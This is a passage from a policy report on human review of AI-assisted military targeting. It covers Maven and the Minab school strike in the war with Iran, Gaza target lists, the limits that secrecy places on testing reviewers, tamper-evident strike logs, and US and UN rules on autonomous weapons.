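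The reported 10 per cent error rate is also uncertain. If the sample contained 100 names, ten errors would be compatible with a true rate of about 5 to 18 per cent. The rate also depends on whether the people who checked the sample counted someone who worked for Hamas's civil administration as a militant. If a commander later accepted a lower level of confidence, the list would be longer and contain a larger share of mistakes, so the estimate from the old sample would no longer apply.

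These rates exclude people killed alongside a correctly identified man. The officers said the army at times accepted as many as 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, often in attacks on family homes. The military denied this too, saying it assessed each strike individually and never attacked when the expected harm was excessive. If the officers are right, a perfect check of identity would not have saved most of those civilians, because people had decided in advance that their deaths were acceptable.

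### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

By the time the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, it had spent years turning Maven into a system for planning whole operations. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, describes software that combines more than 150 kinds of data for commanders. Staff used to need hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and check them against an operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, they did much of that work in several minutes.

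Reports differ slightly on Maven's role in choosing targets. NBC News cited two people who said the military was using Palantir's systems to identify potential targets, according to Newswav. The Washington Post reported that Maven was generating and prioritizing targets, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026). Central Command carried out the attack. Its head, Admiral Cooper, promised in March that humans would always make the final decisions.

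The role of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, is harder to establish. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the US military used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic and the Pentagon then fell out over safeguards in the company's contract, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI. The report about Venezuela is not evidence that Claude found or ranked targets in Iran.

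The pace of the campaign is better documented. The figure of 86 seconds per decision comes from the first day's thousand targets, and the Pentagon gave a total of 13,000 targets for the first weeks, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news item relaying an article in The Atlantic.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The Bloomberg investigation reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Other counts are higher. In March, Common Dreams reported at least 175 killed, and in June the Associated Press' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) reported more than 165. Iranian state media's figure is 168, as given in Press TV's *Pentagon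 delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026).

The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images indicate that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a soccer pitch and play markings. At least one American analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting, so that database still listed the school as a military facility seven years later.

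In early March, a preliminary American review concluded that the United States was probably responsible. A full Pentagon investigation began that month. Its report remains unpublished, but officials involved in it described its findings to Bloomberg in September. In their account, several failures combined:

- The intelligence on the site was out of date.
- The order for an overwhelming first strike left little time to finalise the targets.
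- Some staff at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven.
- Nobody from the teams that work to reduce civilian harm reviewed the site.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut those teams by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's had shrunk from ten people to one. Their review was routine but not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether a review would have saved the school. The furniture workshop's division of tasks allows 30 minutes per target for law and civilian harm. At that rate, reviewing a thousand targets would take 500 hours, or more than six working days for the old team of ten.

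United Nations investigators were harsher. On 17 September they found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. They said this failure "went beyond negligence". Their report also covered a strike in Lamerd on the same day as the Minab strike, in which tungsten pellets hit a sports complex and a residential area and killed 22 people, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. A White House spokeswoman quoted in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* dismissed the UN Human Rights Council and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

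The American findings may take longer to appear. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a July CNN report that a separate review of the intelligence was delayed. In October, Pentagon officials planned to hold back the main report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said only that the investigation was continuing. On 22 November, after the elections, 72news.ru still described the causes as undisclosed.

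### Did AI play a part?

In April, *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) described the bombing as blamed primarily on human error, with people acting too quickly on faulty intelligence. The September account adds reliance on software, but relying on a program for something it doesn't do is also a human error.

The school's wrong label was years old and came from a database. None of the officials claimed that a program had mistaken a playground for a barracks. According to people involved in the investigation, the site went into Maven with that label, along with other potential targets, and eventually emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day. The software therefore seems to have passed on the mistake, and it may have helped rank the school highly. The New Indian Express rightly cautions that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided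 on its own to attack a school.

The officials' most specific criticism is that Maven did not flag old or inconsistent intelligence, as some staff had expected it to. The officials could not explain why. Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

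This is an error of omission, which the aircraft-recognition experiments could not capture. A written task division could have helped more here than at almost any other point. If it had named the person who compares each target's classification with recent images, staff could hardly have believed that Maven was doing so. That person would also have needed a recent image, in which anyone could see a soccer pitch within minutes. More time with the Maven file alone might not have helped, because the analyst's 2019 remarks were in another system.

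After the strike, Palantir gave Maven a function that staff had wrongly assumed it already had. The software now rechecks the underlying intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the software had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many. If those were mistakes in targets that reviewers had already approved, Central Command could use them to start estimating how many errors its reviewers miss.

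### The approval button

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI on 16 September, the day before the UN investigators announced their findings. Oliverio reported that one witness, Anna Mysyshyn, co-founder of the Institute for Innovative Governance, told the commission that an approval button alone does not demonstrate control. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), names the other four witnesses, who are from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and the University of Massachusetts.

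The two wars illustrate her argument. The Israeli military and the officers who spoke to +972 agree that a person approved the targets. Cooper describes the same arrangement for Iran. If so, somebody approved the strike on the school. In a log that records only the decision, that approval would look the same as approval of a strike on a real naval headquarters. To tell them apart, an investigator needs to know what information was on the reviewer's screen, how old it was and how long the reviewer looked at it.

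In March, Democratic members of the House asked Hegseth whether the military used Maven to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a human verified that the target was accurate. A yes to the second question would prove little, because someone who compared the target with the outdated database would have found a match and could honestly have called the target verified.

### Strikes counted, rejections not

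Reporting from wars is the only evidence of how people review targets in real operations, when commanders want many targets quickly. Experiments would not have revealed that officers had permission to adopt a target list without reading it, or that staff believed their software had a function it lacked. But sources can choose what to tell reporters. Officers troubled by what they did are more likely to call a journalist than officers who found the work routine. Officials describing an internal inquiry may want to shift blame to a political appointee or a contractor, and the contractor has a strong incentive to blame the data.

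The most reliable points are those that opposing sides agree on. Pentagon officials and independent satellite images both indicate that the information on the school was old, and Palantir does not dispute it. Claims about how much Maven contributed come almost entirely from unnamed officials. Sometimes nobody can say whether AI was involved at all, as the Pentagon conceded about strikes in Iraq in 2024.

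The governments have published totals of targets found and struck, but these accounts give no override rate or detection rate for either war. Like the accident investigations, they omit the mistakes that reviewers caught. Staff may have removed other schools from the American target list before the attack began, or they may have removed none. Records of rejected targets would show this, if Central Command kept any.

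## How classified data limits review and testing

If Central Command kept records of the targets its staff rejected, they are almost certainly secret. Armed forces have good reasons for secrecy, above all the safety of informants, but it makes review and testing harder. Operators may see a recommendation without its sources. Testers need secret files and people with clearance to read them. Overseers in legislatures, courts or research groups usually see neither the files nor the test results. Each group needs a different remedy, because a summary written for senators does not help an analyst who has ten minutes to judge a building.

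### Two reports that may be one

Suppose a program flags a building, and only 20 per cent of the buildings it flags in this way are valid targets. The reviewer also has two intelligence reports, each of which is five times as likely to turn up for a valid target as for a harmless building. A 20 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. If the two reports are independent, the reviewer can multiply the odds by five twice:

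0.25 × 5 × 5 = 6.25, a chance of 6.25 ÷ 7.25, or 86 per cent.

If both reports come from the same informant, the second adds no new evidence, so the reviewer should multiply the odds only once. That gives odds of 1.25, or a 56 per cent chance.

The file may look the same whether the reports come from one source or two, because intelligence services disguise their sources. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is an even chance of a single source, and a source reports half of all valid targets and a tenth of all harmless buildings. The probability that the target is valid is then 63 per cent. Averaging the probabilities for the two cases gives 71 per cent, which is too high because two reports are more likely to agree if they have the same origin.

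| What the reviewer knows about the two reports | Chance that the target is valid | Wrong targets among 100 such approvals |
|---|---|---|
| They are independent | 86% | 14 |
| They come from one source | 56% | 44 |
| Either is equally likely | 63% | 37 |

More time doesn't help a reviewer who can't find out which row applies. The software can also mistakenly score the reports as independent, and the reviewer then sees a confidence figure 30 points too high. In the furniture workshop case, one informant might have told an agency that the vans carry drone parts and given a second agency the phone numbers it links to the militia. The file would appear to contain two kinds of evidence, but both would come from the same man, who may have a grudge against the owner.

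Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg (2024) that a human checks every step that involves AI and that "it tends to be pretty obvious when something is off". That is plausible when a program mistakes a lorry for a rocket launcher, because the reviewer can look at the lorry, but a reviewer would see nothing wrong when two reports share a source.

A label showing that reports share a source, without identifying it, could solve much of this problem. An officer who is allowed to see the sources would mark the two reports "same source", and the reviewer would count the shared evidence only once. The American agency that runs Maven's image recognition provides a partial precedent. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), the agency's director said it used AI so routinely that it had created a standard disclosure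 for intelligence products made with it. The disclosure tells readers that AI helped make a product, but not whether two products rely on the same intercepted call.

The security objection to labeling sources is that the labels reveal patterns. If an enemy captures the files on twelve targets and finds the same source's label on all of them, it can identify the source by working out who knew about all twelve places. The force can reduce this risk by using new labels for each target, or by stating only how many separate sources there are. But then reviewers can't tell when a report comes from a source who was wrong before, so the officer who assigns the labels has to keep track of each source's errors.

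Labels also cover only known dependence between reports. Two informants who heard the same rumour would still count as two independent sources if nobody knew about the overlap. Labels still seem worth the risk, because the reviewers already have clearance and their files contain material far more sensitive than a note that two reports overlap.

### Secret files and the people who may read them

To replay past cases, a tester needs reviewers who are allowed to read the old files but did not work on them. If a hundred people have the right clearance and sixty of them took part in the campaign, the tester has forty to choose from.

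Comparing two review procedures takes about 700 judgements on wrong recommendations, or 17 to 18 for each of forty reviewers. At twenty minutes a file, each reviewer would need nearly 12 hours if half the recommendations were wrong, or 58 hours if one in ten were, which is more realistic. The test is feasible in peacetime, but a headquarters at war is unlikely to release forty people for a week and a half. Finding enough already confirmed mistakes to use in the test may be even harder.

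In the United States, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation could run such tests. Congress created the director's office in 1983 to check independently whether weapons work, and Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered deep cuts to it in May 2025. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, lists the office's authorised civilian posts by department. They add up to 89 before the order, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. A letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites the same audit for a fall from 126 to 30, which uses a different starting point and leaves out the partial recovery. Officials told DefenseScoop at the time of the order that the office had 82 civilians. On any of these counts, it lost more than half of its civilian staff within weeks.

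The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year, for several reasons. GAO reports that the remaining staff had to cover more programmes than before, or programmes in fields they did not know. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract, and they had fewer secure rooms for classified work. GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee classified programmes, and whether the office needs more secure workspace.

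GAO examined weapon programmes in general, so its findings don't show how well anyone tests targeting software. But testers need a secure room to replay classified files, and reviewers need to know the type of target involved. An expert in ships, for example, is poorly qualified to judge whether an analyst should have recognised a building as a bakery.

Giving more testers clearance also has risks. Each could leak secrets or be targeted by foreign spies, and someone who tests many systems knows the weaknesses of all of them. But a few dozen testers add little to that danger, and the Pentagon already trusted an outside body, the Institute for Defense Analyses, to manage its raw test data. The testers' independence is a bigger worry, because Hegseth could cut the office that judges his department's weapons.

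### Tests without secrets

Researchers without clearance can use stand-in tasks, such as the aircraft identification at West Point or the simulated battles in the Air Force's DASH experiments. These are cheap to run, and other researchers can repeat them.

The shared-source problem would suit this method well. Participants would get invented files with two reports on each building. One group would be told that the reports share a source, another that they are independent, and a third nothing about the sources. In the example above, participants who reason correctly should be 30 points less confident when the reports share a source. The experiment would also show how many people in the third group ask about the sources before they approve the target.

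A realistic stand-in could still help an enemy by showing what reviewers see on their screens, which clues they rely on and which mistakes the force worries about. Designers can avoid this by inventing the town and the clues, but then the results are weaker evidence about the real system.

A force could test how well the stand-in substitutes for secret files by giving the same cleared reviewers both. If the procedure that catches more errors in the stand-in also catches more in the secret files, outside researchers could use the stand-in to compare procedures, and cleared testers would need to repeat the secret version only occasionally. The force could publish whether the two results agreed without releasing any files. Outsiders would know which review procedure works better, but not how many errors reviewers miss in a particular headquarters.

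### The double black box

The legal scholar Ashley Deeks has the best-known account of why overseers struggle. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she argues that national security decisions were already a black box because governments classify them, Congress has too few staff and too little expertise to examine them, and courts mostly defer to the executive. The government now makes some of these decisions with software whose workings its own users can't understand. An overseer who gains access to the classified information may therefore find that officials can't explain the software's recommendation.

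Deeks worries that officials who work in secret get sloppy, think alike and miss things that outsiders would notice. She does not assume that they are malicious or incompetent. In *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book on the subject, Patel (2025) writes that secrecy will make it hard for government lawyers to trace the data behind a program, especially if a contractor trained it. Patel adds that members of Congress may not know that AI contributed to an intelligence report or to civilian deaths, so they may not know which incidents to investigate.

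Deeks wants Congress to pass a law on high-risk AI in national security, modelled on the rules for covert action, and to require regular reports. She also suggests a joint committee with permanent expert staff. She thinks allies and technology companies could help because they know some of the secrets and the government needs their cooperation. Patel doubts that the companies will restrain anyone, because they push hard for military use of AI. She points out that the rules for covert action suit separate events that an agency can report one by one, whereas a program that supports a headquarters may run day and night.

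Secrecy limits the testing of human review more than opaque software does. A tester can measure how many wrong recommendations reviewers reject even if the tester doesn't understand how the program produced them. But the tester does need to know what the program recommended, what the reviewer saw and what the target was, and a force can classify all of this. Opacity becomes a bigger obstacle when an investigator wants to know why the program was wrong, or when a court wants to know who is to blame.

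### A death near Al-Qaim

The information an overseer wants may not exist. On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in retaliation for a deadly drone attack on a base in Jordan. Moore said that month that machine-learning algorithms had helped narrow down the targets, according to The National's *US used AI to find targets for strikes on Syria and Yemen* (2024). She stressed that the software helped find targets, not verify them.

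One strike hit a parked car in western Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The US military later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error. They had reason to ask, because Airwars says Maven's accuracy can drop below 30 per cent in that kind of desert terrain.

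A Central Command spokesperson first said that a comprehensive investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes Moore had described. If the military can't know that, its investigation can hardly have ruled out AI. The second answer is also odd because Moore's figure matches the total number of strikes that night, which suggests that she meant all of them.

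The military may never have recorded which targets came from the software, may have a record that the spokesperson couldn't access, or may not have wanted to answer. Airwars has read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target. CJTF-OIR, the American-led coalition in Iraq and Syria, lists the February strike in one of its public reports. The entry just before it, for a strike in December 2023, gives the date, place, casualties, case number and map coordinates, but not how the target was chosen.

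Officials investigated al-Rawi's death, but two years after the strike they could not or would not say whether a program had helped select the target. The case therefore doesn't show that AI caused the death. No one can calculate how often reviewers catch the software's errors without knowing which targets it proposed.

U.S. Central Command says its findings sometimes differ from those of outside groups because its reviewers use classified reports the public can't see. That must often be true, since drone video can show things a reporter on the street can't. But outsiders can't tell whether secret evidence decided a particular case or nobody investigated it.

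### What happened to the inspectors

An inspector general works inside the department but is supposed to be independent of its leaders, and has staff cleared to see classified data. The DoD Inspector General (2026), in a report dated 13 May 2026, examined a 2022 plan of 133 actions for reducing civilian harm. The department had carried out much of the plan by February 2025. Officials then proposed to shrink or abolish the programme. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but the work had largely stopped. None of the plan's eleven objectives was complete by the deadline.

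The Army was building a data platform on which all commands would report civilian harm in the same format. The platform was due to go into use on 1 October 2025, but the Army ended the funding after completing three of five trial versions. The platform was supposed to help the department's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence with three of the nine tasks the law assigns to the center.

The abandoned database would also have helped testers. Reports of civilian harm are one of the few sources of ground truth after an attack, and recording them in a common format would have made it easier to estimate what share of approved targets were wrong. When the inspector general's findings came out, the commander of the war with Iran said that the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept (2026) pointed out that the military could have used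 the database for this.

Officials also refused to let the inspectors observe a meeting of the committee in charge of the plan or use the tool that tracked the plan's progress, saying the tool's data were too unreliable to be worth reading. The Joint Staff insisted that it had verified the commands' progress, but the inspectors couldn't check this without the tool. The DoD Inspector General has a legal right to the people and materials it needs, as it reminded a command in a notice that same month. Inspectors with clearances and this right can evidently still be refused information if nobody enforces the right.

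The Pentagon disputes part of the inspectors' conclusions. Its policy chief replied that the centre satisfies the law because it still has full-time staff, and that the programme should reflect the current leadership's priorities. Critics think the inspectors were too mild. In The Intercept, a former head of harm assessments at the centre called their report a "whitewash". Just Security notes that the administration had abruptly dismissed the previous inspector general, and that the successor's past affiliation with Trump has raised doubts about the office's independence.

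The same office, the DoD Inspector General, had finished a review of targeting itself in February 2026. The public can see only the title of its *Management Advisory*, which calls for standard terminology and other good practices in targeting, and the fact that it contains two recommendations. The rest is classified, and the office offers no redacted version. The May report suggests part of the subject by referring readers to the advisory on whether the Joint Staff has properly standardised the words for levels of certainty in intelligence and operations. Such standards would matter to every reviewer. If an intelligence officer writes "probable" to mean 60 per cent and the reviewer reads it as 90, the reviewer will approve targets that the officer would have doubted.

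### Would error rates help the enemy?

The simplest figures a force could publish are an overall detection rate and false rejection rate, with the number of cases used to calculate them. Its security staff would object that the enemy could learn from these figures how easily it can fool the reviewers.

The Pentagon made a similar argument on 30 July 2026, when its test office took 25 years of unclassified annual reports off its public website. The department said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). Readers now need a military access card. The argument has some merit, because a program can compare thousands of pages on hundreds of weapons much faster than analysts can. But the documents had been public for years, and on 17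 August the watchdog group POGO found them still on the same site, without links, and copied them.

Warren and Representative Donald Norcross told Hegseth in their August letter that the law requires an unclassified version of the annual report whenever the full one is classified. Military Times quotes an analyst who warns that Congress will have less information for deciding which weapons to buy.

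The danger of publishing test results for target review depends on how detailed they are. If a force announces that its reviewers catch 60 per cent of wrong recommendations, an enemy who puts out decoys learns that four in ten of those that fool the software will also fool the reviewers. That is of little use to the enemy, who would put out decoys anyway because they are cheap. A table of detection rates by type of building, sensor and weather would be far more useful, because it would show which disguise works best. Publishing false rejection rates could do even more harm. If they showed that reviewers reject a fifth of the real missile launchers next to clinics and hardly any elsewhere, the enemy would have a reason to park more launchers beside clinics, which would put patients in danger.

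Publishing a single pair of figures a year late seems safe enough, because more specific weaknesses are already public. Airwars reports that snow, dense foliage and decoys hamper Maven, and Moore told Bloomberg that an AI tool for recommending weapons and the order of attack "frequently fell short" of humans in exercises. Yearly figures would let an enemy see whether the force is improving, which is a real but modest risk.

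The US government has released figures and findings from secret work before. The Department of Defense sends Congress a yearly report on civilian casualties in its operations. Congress has also required officials to review important rulings of the secret surveillance court for release, and Patel credits the redacted versions with showing the public how some surveillance programmes work and whether agencies obey the rules. A tester with security clearance would still have to vouch for any detection rates released, because outsiders could not check the count.

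### Logs that nobody can quietly change

A log could preserve the facts about a strike without publishing them. It would record the reviewer's decision, the evidence on the reviewer's screen, and whether software proposed the target and, if so, which version. At the end of each day, a computer would calculate a short code from the whole log that would change if anyone altered an entry. The force would keep the log and give only the code to a court or a committee of the legislature. Years later, an investigator with access to the log could recalculate the code and compare it with the original to check whether anyone had changed the log since.

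An enemy can't work backwards from the code to the log, so the code is useless to them. The log is a much more attractive target for spies, since it would collect recommendations, evidence and rejected targets in one place. A force could store it in separate parts and leave out the names of sources. Some officers will also fear that investigators will second-guess every decision, and may write their entries with that in mind. Automatic entries from the software, like the data tapes on the Vincennes, limit this.

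Sealing a log can't correct an entry that was false from the start, and it achieves nothing if the force alone decides when to open it. The law could require a cleared investigator to open the log whenever a force accepts that it has killed a civilian. The American condolence letter to al-Rawi's family is dated 29 January 2025, so under this rule the investigator would have had to open the log for that strike more than a year before the spokesperson said there was no way of knowing.

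## What laws, directives and treaty drafts require

A duty to open the log after a civilian's death would have to come from a statute, a treaty or a force's own regulations. Such texts already deal with human control over weapons. This section examines whether any of them requires a force to divide its targeting tasks in advance or to prove that human review works. Their rules on testing mostly concern the weapon, and a missile can pass those tests and work as designed but still hit a building that the reviewers should have rejected.

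### The American directive

The main American rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, and the department revised it in January 2023. That revision was still the basis of American policy in May 2026, according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute, West Point's centre for the law of war.

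The directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that a person has selected. "Appropriate" has no fixed meaning. The US government explained in 2018 that the right level can differ between weapons, between kinds of war, and even between functions of one weapon. A person can exercise judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without operating it by hand.

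In the Lieber Institute article's example, a system that shoots down drones may need less human input in the moment than a loitering munition over a city. Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept much of this, since their if-then rules also vary the level of control with the situation. But they want states to agree on the rules and write them down, whereas the directive leaves American officials to decide the level of control for each weapon.

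The directive requires senior officials to review a covered weapon twice. Before formal development begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before the weapon goes into service, it needs approval again, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive doesn't require a written division of tasks between humans and machines, though the reviewing officials could demand one.

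The directive's testing rules are stricter. Developers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that it completes its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or request operator input. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, it must be tested again. The directive also requires training, written procedures, and controls that trained operators can readily understand.

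Those are useful conditions for human review, but a force could meet all of them without knowing how many errors its operators catch. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had also been trained, but to react quickly and trust the system.

The directive's bigger gap is that it doesn't apply to systems that are not weapons, so decision-support software that launches nothing appears to fall outside it, however many targets the software nominates. It can be hard to tell whether software is part of a weapon. When a human approves a target in the US Army's system, the software automatically sends the fire order to the artillery, and officials could reasonably treat the software and artillery as one semi-autonomous weapon. If they don't, the Pentagon's strictest rules on autonomy, which apply to weapons that attack without human approval, won't cover software whose mistakes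 only a human approver can stop.

Congress has mostly asked for information. Under the defence authorisation acts for fiscal 2024 to 2026, the Pentagon must notify Congress of changes to the directive within 30 days, report every year until the end of 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, and disclose any waiver of the senior review. These reports would show which weapons are in use, but not how often human reviewers reject a wrong target. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill introduced in June 2026, shows that at least one senator wants legislation on the subject.

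Contracts could also set rules, since the Pentagon buys its AI models from private companies. In its dispute with Anthropic, the department resisted extra limits on fully autonomous weapons and insisted on access for "any lawful use". According to the Lieber Institute article, the agreement it then reached with OpenAI refers to human control that existing policy already requires.

### Why Washington rejects a fixed standard

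American diplomats have long opposed a fixed international standard of human control. They argue that the law of war already requires human judgement in telling fighters from civilians, weighing civilian harm and taking precautions, and that commanders remain answerable whatever the machine does. They also say a fixed standard would hold American forces back against enemies who ignore it.

The worry about enemies carries some weight against a rule that every review must last twenty minutes, but much less against a duty to test reviewers. A test leaves the military free to decide how much human judgement to use, and shows how much protection that amount gives. A headquarters that considers 86 seconds "appropriate" can find out what its reviewers catch in that time, instead of relying only on the opinion of the approving officials.

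The Lieber Institute article, which is fairly sympathetic to the American position, ends with a similar doubt. It cites the reports of twenty-second approvals in Gaza and warns that the flexible standard could become "more formal than substantive". It suggests minimum review protocols, more explainable systems and stricter control for high-risk functions. A minimum review protocol would partly divide the tasks between humans and machines, and officials could add one to the directive without a treaty. But a force could adopt all three suggestions and still not know its detection rate.

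### Reviews that a state conducts on itself

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. The requirement applies to the treaty's parties. Each state conducts its own reviews, and the protocol doesn't require it to publish the results, so outsiders seldom learn what the reviewing lawyers asked or were told.

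The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Membership is a poor guide to practice. Ukraine's delegate pointed out at UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures, while some parties have none. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of part of those talks, records his statement.

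A missile is more clearly a "means or method of warfare" than a program that nominates targets. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* draws on cyber weapons to consider which AI tools deserve scrutiny and when a tool that keeps learning needs a new review. There is a good argument for legally reviewing programs that nominate targets. A lawyer who approves one because a human checks every recommendation can't assess it properly without knowing how many errors those checks stop.

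This reading of Article 36 would already give parties a reason to test their human reviewers. But the wording doesn't explicitly require such tests, and a state that preferred a narrower reading could review the program as software or decide that it needs no review. Because the reviews stay secret, other states might never find out which it had done.

### Which systems the UN draft covers

The talks in Geneva take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts met there for a total of 30 days to work out the elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group worked by consensus, so any party could block the text, and it had no mandate to decide whether the instrument would be binding.

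The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (draft of 18 December 2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. A weapon can meet this definition even if somebody set its target parameters beforehand. A decision-support system doesn't meet it, because it doesn't attack anything.

On the last day of the talks, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said delegates understood the final version of this paragraph to cover what a system is capable of, regardless of what its designers intended. He added that the group had considered other approaches but not adopted them. According to a United Nations transcript of the session, he also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular enemy formation. If they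 name only a category and the system works out which objects belong to it, the system is autonomous.

The chair's reading is that a weapon isn't autonomous if it can only attack specific targets a commander has approved, such as twelve drone workshops listed by address, but is autonomous if the commander approves "drone workshops in this district" and the weapon finds them. The chair's emphasis on capability also suggests that a Patriot battery, which has an automatic mode, could count as autonomous even while its crew uses the manual one.

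### What the draft leaves to people

The December draft comes closer to a task division than the American directive because it names some tasks that states should keep for humans. States should ensure that a human assesses the legal obligations, and that no system can significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, even by learning during the mission. They should also restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and ensure that someone can switch the weapon off in time or that it disables itself.

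The draft doesn't specify what the human has to see, how long the assessment should take, or what happens if that time isn't available. A state could satisfy it by naming a legal adviser for the legal assessment and giving that adviser two minutes. The furniture workshop's task division had columns for all three details, so observers can check the task itself and not only who was assigned to it.

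The group adopted its final report by consensus. Delegates had agreed to "stop the clock", and the chair dated the adoption Friday 4 September 2026, although Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of the next day. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, considers the result significantly watered down and blames Russia, the United States and others.

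| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Adopted text of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase for human control | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "control and human judgment", as delegates quoted it |
| Law that control should secure | International law, in particular humanitarian law | Humanitarian law only, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Stages covered | Design, development and use | No reference to design and development |
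| Ethics | "due regard for ethical considerations" | No reference |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Absent, but included in later drafts | No reference |

The new order of the words "control" and "human" matters because the December phrase made clear that the control must be human. Three days before the adoption, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty had asked delegates to link "human" to both nouns. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece also preferred the earlier wording but accepted the change because the rest of the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. The United States had refused the term "human control" in March and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead, so the new order was probably a concession to Washington. If Greece is right, the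 change makes little difference in substance.

The loss of "design and development" seems more serious for dividing tasks in advance. Designers largely decide what a reviewer can see, which alternatives the program drops, and whether the screen has a button for asking a question, so much of the division is built in before an officer uses the system. But the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that the chair told delegates afterwards that the text has risk measures for various stages of a weapon's life, so the adopted text isn't limited to the moment of use.

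Traceability would have helped investigators. The US military could not say whether software had proposed the target of the strike near Al-Qaim. Some people took the word to mean tracing an attack back to a responsible commander, but the British delegate explained that engineers use it to mean the ability to reconstruct a system's data and the logic behind its outputs. The United Kingdom suggested keeping only "explainability", which it considered clearer, but the group kept neither term.

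### Realistic tests and automation bias

Under the December draft, states should test weapons, including in "realistic simulations of their use in operational environments", so that people understand the weapons' capabilities and limits. States should also take measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". These two provisions are the closest the draft comes to requiring a test of human review. A simulation could include the operators, and a state can hardly tell whether it has reduced automation bias without measuring it.

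But neither sentence obliges the state to measure anything about the operators. It could run the simulation with the weapon alone, give its staff a lecture on automation bias and claim to have complied. An earlier version referred to bias that states should "detect, correct or mitigate", according to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* from Reaching Critical Will, which follows the talks for a peace organisation. A duty to detect bias would have been easier to turn into a test than one to "prevent and mitigate" it, though the latter sounds more ambitious.

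In *Box IV*, a March 2026 statement to the group, Stop Killer Robots asked states to negotiate the text into a legally binding instrument. The campaign therefore wanted to delete the words "in addition to their legal obligations", which placed the tests and the measures against bias outside a state's legal duties.

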